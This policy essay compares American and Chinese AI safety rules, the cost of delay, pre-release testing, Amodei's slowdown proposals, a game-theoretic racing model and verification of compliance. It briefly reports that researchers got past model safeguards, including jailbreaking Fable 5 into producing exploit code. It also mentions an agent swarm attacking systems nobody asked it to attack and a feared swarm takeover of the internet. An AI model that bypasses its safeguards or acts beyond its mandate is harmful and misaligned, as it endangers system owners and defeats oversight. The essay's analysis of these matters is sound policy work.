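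The behaviour of Chinese models also suggests that the rules do little about dangerous abilities. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with possible military uses, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past its successor's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this result, but it fits what SaferAI found.

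China's rules are a poor substitute for safety rules, but they still delay releases. A month spent checking a chatbot's political answers delays it as much as a month spent checking whether it can hack a bank. The stage at which a rule applies matters more for the race than the rule's purpose. China's assessments apply to public services, not to training or internal research, so an American review before release would have a rough Chinese counterpart, but an American limit on training would not.

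China's position could also change. Alexander notes that people there are also debating whether they can put safety first without losing to the United States. Advocates of speed in each country can cite competition from the other as a reason not to slow down.

### How AI differs from the older technologies

Any fixed delay is more dangerous in AI than in the older cases because leads in AI are very short. In the 1980s, American patients got new drugs an average of 1.9 years later than British patients, and the American drug industry stayed strong. The same delay in AI would be about four times the six-month lead. A single wait as long as Baidu's would leave the leading American companies roughly level with their Chinese rivals, if those rivals faced no delay.

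AI is also unusually easy to copy, which mostly makes delay less dangerous. When the leader slows, the follower has less to copy and slows somewhat too, and a leader that falls behind can catch up by copying. American companies can download and study Kimi or GLM-5.3 as long as Chinese companies keep publishing the weights. The United States had no comparably easy way to copy South Korea's skill at building reactors after losing its own.

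Copying reduces the benefits of caution as well as its drawbacks. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and about five months later Z.ai had published a model with similar abilities. Uren (2026) had already argued, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that such abilities could no longer be kept from malicious users. That is true in the long run, but the restriction still gave defenders some time. They used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything comparable.

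The United States is now trying to make copying harder. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes how Chinese companies stayed close behind by using smuggled American chips, chips rented in other countries and the outputs of American models, and how Washington and American laboratories acted against all three in November 2026. He shows the lead growing as a result, from between three and six months to nine months. If these measures succeeded, though, Chinese companies would depend less on American models, so an American slowdown would slow them down less.

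AI's reliance on chips gives the United States more room to deliberate, because a rule on testing models doesn't change how many chips either country has. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one. Huawei is also on course to produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026).

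The shortage of computing capacity affects Chinese companies. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. A company in that position would struggle to take full advantage of an American pause, however good its researchers were.

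This protection isn't permanent. Trade data suggest that smugglers moved about $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. A change in American export policy could let in far more. Companies could also build their next data centres in other countries if American rules became burdensome enough. The world's annual additions of computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, each year's additions will exceed those of all earlier years combined, so where companies build next matters more than where their chips are now.

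Delay could use up much more of a country's lead if AI speeds up AI research. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's general index in November 2026, five points above the previous record and above the earlier trend. Bogaart and colleagues say that AI's contributions to research could accelerate progress, but they caution that this score is only one data point.

If AI eventually doubles the speed of research, a laboratory that stops for a month will lose two months of progress at today's pace. China could copy the AI systems doing this research, but with a seventh of America's compute it could run far fewer of them, so the American lead might grow if neither country stopped. If the United States alone stopped at that stage, it would give up an unusually large advantage. But mistakes could also be most dangerous then, because researchers would have less time to understand each system before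 it helped build the next one.

A wait that applied only to public release would use up much less of a lead, because the company could keep using the new model in its own research. But the rule would then not cover internal research, the use of AI that speeds up the race most.

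## Which AI safety rules a country can adopt alone, and which need its rivals

The United States leads China in AI by about six months, so it can adopt some safety rules without falling behind, whatever China does. Other rules would put it behind unless Chinese companies slowed down too. American lawmakers and companies have proposed rules of both kinds, from filing a report to stopping research.

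### Disclosure and incident reports

The mildest rules are already law in two states. California's SB 53, dated 29 September 2025 in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires the largest developers to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, issue transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to the state. According to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*, the law focuses on companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with at least 10²⁶ calculations. They have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if harm is imminent.

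New York's RAISE Act is very similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two laws require identical safety plans and transparency reports. New York is stricter about incidents. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) points out that companies must report an incident within 72 hours, even if they only reasonably believe it has happened.

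Neither law makes a company wait for approval, so the delay should be a few days at most. The closest older law is the GDPR, which also makes companies document what they do and report failures quickly. But the GDPR covers almost every organisation with European customers, and some of the best evidence that it does harm concerns young companies. The California and New York laws exempt start-ups with little revenue from their heaviest duties. They also burden companies little because each company largely chooses its own precautions. A company can comply by publishing a weak plan and following it.

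### Government testing before release

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told federal agencies to design a voluntary review of models that might be dangerous in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are capable enough to be covered. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days. The draft that Trump rejected in May allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order rules out using the review to create a compulsory licence.

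The executive order places the 30 days of access before a company releases a model to "other trusted partners". A company that gives selected partners a model two weeks before the public therefore can't count those two weeks towards the review. Summaries of the order often get this timing slightly wrong. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), for example, describes access for 30 days "before deployment".

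Officials can test a model while its developer finishes its own checks. In the weeks before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the company, the American and British governments and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards. A government review could delay a release by up to about a month, or not at all. The United States could accept that delay alone if companies kept working on their next models in the meantime.

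This resembles American drug law between 1938 and 1962, when a company could sell a new medicine after 60 days unless the FDA objected. But that review was compulsory, and the FDA could block the sale. A medicine also stays the same after approval, whereas a developer may change its model every few weeks and users may find a way around its safeguards the day after the test. Testing every update would take much longer than testing each model once. Officials don't have to follow patients for years, though, to find out whether a model can hack a computer.

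### A power to block release

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for compulsory tests of the most powerful AI models. Independent experts would check for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, or reverse its release. Amodei wants the law to limit this power to the four dangers and to guard against political favouritism. He based the proposal mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, though Graylin and Rosenwasser compare the tests to the FDA's.

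A model that passes could face no delay, while the delay for one that fails has no fixed limit and depends on how quickly the developer can fix the problem. The United States had an early example that same month.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners who defend computer systems. Three days later, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's employees, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order applied only to foreigners, though some accounts call it a ban on the models, and that the company had to cut off every customer to be sure of complying.

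The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access the next day. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic it no longer needed a licence.

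The withdrawal lasted eighteen days, about a tenth of a six-month lead, and Anthropic could continue much of its research during that time. It caused no obvious lasting loss of capability, since Anthropic's Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's general index in November.

The order may have done more harm to sales abroad. The day after it was issued, China's Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised that customers anywhere could run it on their own machines. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat this as a response to the order. Z.ai can't have built the model in a day, but it could have changed the release date or the advertising. Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that foreign customers' trust will be difficult to repair, though they published this on the day access returned, before anyone could have measured the damage.

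A permanent power to block releases would resemble drug approval after 1962. The American drug industry stayed strong partly because foreign companies needed the same approval to sell in the United States. A law on AI could also cover Chinese companies that sell services to Americans, but it would be much harder to stop Americans from downloading an open-weight model from a foreign website. The June order was even less favourable to American companies than drug approval, because it closed foreign markets to Anthropic and left them open to Z.ai.

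The order itself was more like the dispute over Hoechst's insulin plant. A German court stopped the plant because no statute covered gene technology, and Garekar notes that the US government used export law because it had no AI safety law. Neither company could have known in advance what it had to prove. But Anthropic waited less than three weeks, compared with about nine years for Hoechst, because the department that imposed the order could lift it with a letter.

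Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe models but wants a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It has an obvious interest in such a process because it might face another such order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. After the order against Anthropic, a company may find it hard to refuse such a request or a voluntary review.

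### Slowing down or stopping

On 12 September 2026 Amodei went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and a swarm of agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

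1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

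Amodei writes that companies need not halt training, though he does use the word "slow" and headlines called his proposal a slowdown. Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly agreed. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also backed the call, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang thought the risks were overblown.

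A country could take the first step alone, since evaluators can work while research continues. The second step, slowing development, is much riskier to take alone. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, and that the United States need not lose its lead in a coordinated slowdown. But if only the democracies lost a year, a six-month lead would become a six-month deficit. Anthropic has argued that stricter action on chips and copying could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. With that lead, the United States could give up a year and still be level or ahead.

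Trump dismissed the warnings as "a hoax" and wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president". His former adviser David Sacks replied that a company frightened by its own unreleased models could slow down without anyone's permission. He added that the companies' motives weren't purely altruistic, since they faced enormous legal liability if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. House Speaker Mike Johnson also thought the companies could slow down on their own. Basu (2026) reports in *Washington's AI paralysis* that Johnson warned Congress against rushing into rules for something it didn't yet understand.

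The strictest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced that month. It would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced development and make violations punishable by up to 20 years in prison. The bill also covers systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). It has not become law. In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. American companies could lose their lead under either ban if it lasted longer than a few months and China continued its own development.

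The nearest historical case is the recombinant DNA pause of 1974. Then too, leading researchers asked their own field to stop, and scientists abroad joined them without a treaty. But that pause was short and narrow, and very few companies had money at stake, whereas AI companies would give up progress on their main product. Sacks's advice is closer to what Paul Berg's laboratory did in 1971, when it stopped alone and others got the credit for being first.

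### Why an agreement changes the calculation

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety takes time, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

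Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by an amount *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win by choosing slightly less than *s* − *d*. That gives the follower a payoff of almost *s* − *d*, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it lets the leader win. It will cut its safety to win whenever the first figure is larger, which happens when *s* is greater than *d* ÷ *e*. The leader therefore takes as much care as it can without losing:

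leader's safety = *d* ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1

The chance of disaster is 1 minus this figure:

| Size of the lead | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0% | 0% |

A larger lead makes disaster less likely because the leader can be careful and still win. Less enmity between the teams also helps, because the follower has less reason to take risks to win. Adding teams usually increases the danger, since the leading two are likely to be closer together.

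The danger also grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities. Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 each have a random capability between 0 and 0.6. If neither knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose a safety level of 0.3. If each knows both capabilities, the leader's safety level averages 0.2, because teams that know they are almost equally capable take hardly any precautions.

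Under the same payoffs, an agreement could make both sides better off. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, racing leads to a safety level of 0.6 and is worth 0.6 to the leader and 0.3 to the follower. If both promise full safety, both slow down, but the leader keeps its whole lead and still wins. The outcome is then worth 1 to the leader and 0.5 to the follower.

But the follower can do better still by cheating. If it secretly cuts its safety to just under 0.7, it wins and gets almost 0.7 instead of 0.5. Suppose that being caught means going back to the race, which is worth 0.3 to the follower. It will then keep its promise only if the chance of being caught, *p*, is high enough:

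0.7 × (1 − *p*) + 0.3 × *p* < 0.5, so *p* must be more than 50%

These numbers only illustrate the logic. In the real contest, companies copy one another, there may be no single winner, and some precautions, such as guarding an AI model against spies, may help a country keep its lead. But the simplified model of the race does show what is wrong with Sacks's advice. A company that slows down alone may just hand the lead to a less careful one. An American law that covered every American company would largely solve that problem within the United States, but not between the United States and China.

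### Checking whether rivals comply

Even American companies would struggle to agree on a slowdown without the government. One leading company, quoted in Lawfare, said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers also did so "in a verifiable manner". But competitors that agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern about this inside the companies.

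*Coordinated Pausing* sets out four ways to stop work when a model proves dangerous. Developers could pause under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, use a shared auditor, or obey a law that requires them to pause. A law is the simplest way to avoid antitrust problems, because the companies would be following an order instead of making a deal. Evaluators inside each company could then check that their company complied.

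It would be much harder to check compliance in China. Satellites can find large data centres, but they can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026) points to nuclear agreements, in which technical checks let rival countries cooperate without relying on trust alone. But missiles are easier to count than copies of a computer program. Asilomar is a less encouraging precedent, because Soviet scientists there hid their links to a weapons programme.

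Inspections could also reveal commercial secrets, or show each side how close the other is in the race. Based on the racing model, the race might then be more dangerous than before if the agreement collapsed. Ideally, inspectors would learn whether a laboratory was obeying the limits without learning much about what its models could do.

Rules on release are easier to check than rules on research, because everyone can see when a company releases a model. Unfortunately, a country can adopt many release rules alone but most needs its rivals to comply with limits on research.

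Governments can develop ways of checking compliance before they agree to slow down. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP, 2026). The institute recommends using the government's AI dialogue with China to prepare these checks. Developing them would not slow American companies, so the United States could start without waiting for China.

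The official talks have not got that far. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that in September Washington announced the dialogue and a channel for discussing AI incidents. In November Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen and said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

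US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Even if both countries honour the agreement, it would not limit how quickly either develops AI.

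### Early rules or late ones?

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that small rules now could prevent much harsher ones later. He expects governments to overreact to even a minor AI disaster, as they did with aviation after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If there is a 10% chance of a disaster that leads the government to stop AI development for six months, the expected delay is about 18 days. A rule that halves the chance of disaster shortens the expected delay by nine days, which is more than the few days that disclosure rules are likely to add.

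The older cases support this only if the early rule prevents the disaster. The United States regulated drugs before thalidomide and nuclear plants before Three Mile Island, but both disasters still led to much stricter rules. Recombinant DNA is a better precedent for Alexander, because no disaster occurred and the early guidelines seem to have helped prevent a stricter law.

The case for waiting is that legislators may guess wrong about which risks will matter and then fail to correct the law. Amodei used to make this argument. In 2023 and 2024 he thought detailed legislation would probably create pointless paperwork while missing the greatest dangers. He says Anthropic learned this from its own voluntary safety policy, under which unimportant requirements could take up 95% of the effort while some of the biggest risks were not on the list. A law with the same flaws would be much harder to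 fix than a company's policy.

California first tried a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required shutdown mechanisms and extensive testing. The governor vetoed it in 2024 amid fears that it would harm the state's competitiveness. SB 53 began with disclosure instead, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes its aim as building evidence for future regulation without halting the technology's development.

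When AI improves quickly, waiting for evidence also risks making laws too late. Amodei supported disclosure laws in 2025, compulsory testing in June 2026 and a slower pace of development by September. A legislature that needed two years to pass disclosure laws would have done so after he had begun supporting a slowdown. In June he was already worried that governments' first steps were at least a year behind the technology.

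An early rule does less harm if officials can revise it easily, as NIH did with its recombinant DNA guidelines. New York lawmakers rewrote the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* before it took effect, and its section on rulemaking authority may let officials update some details without another vote. A law could also expire after a few years unless legislators renewed it, but companies would then have to plan without knowing which rules would survive.
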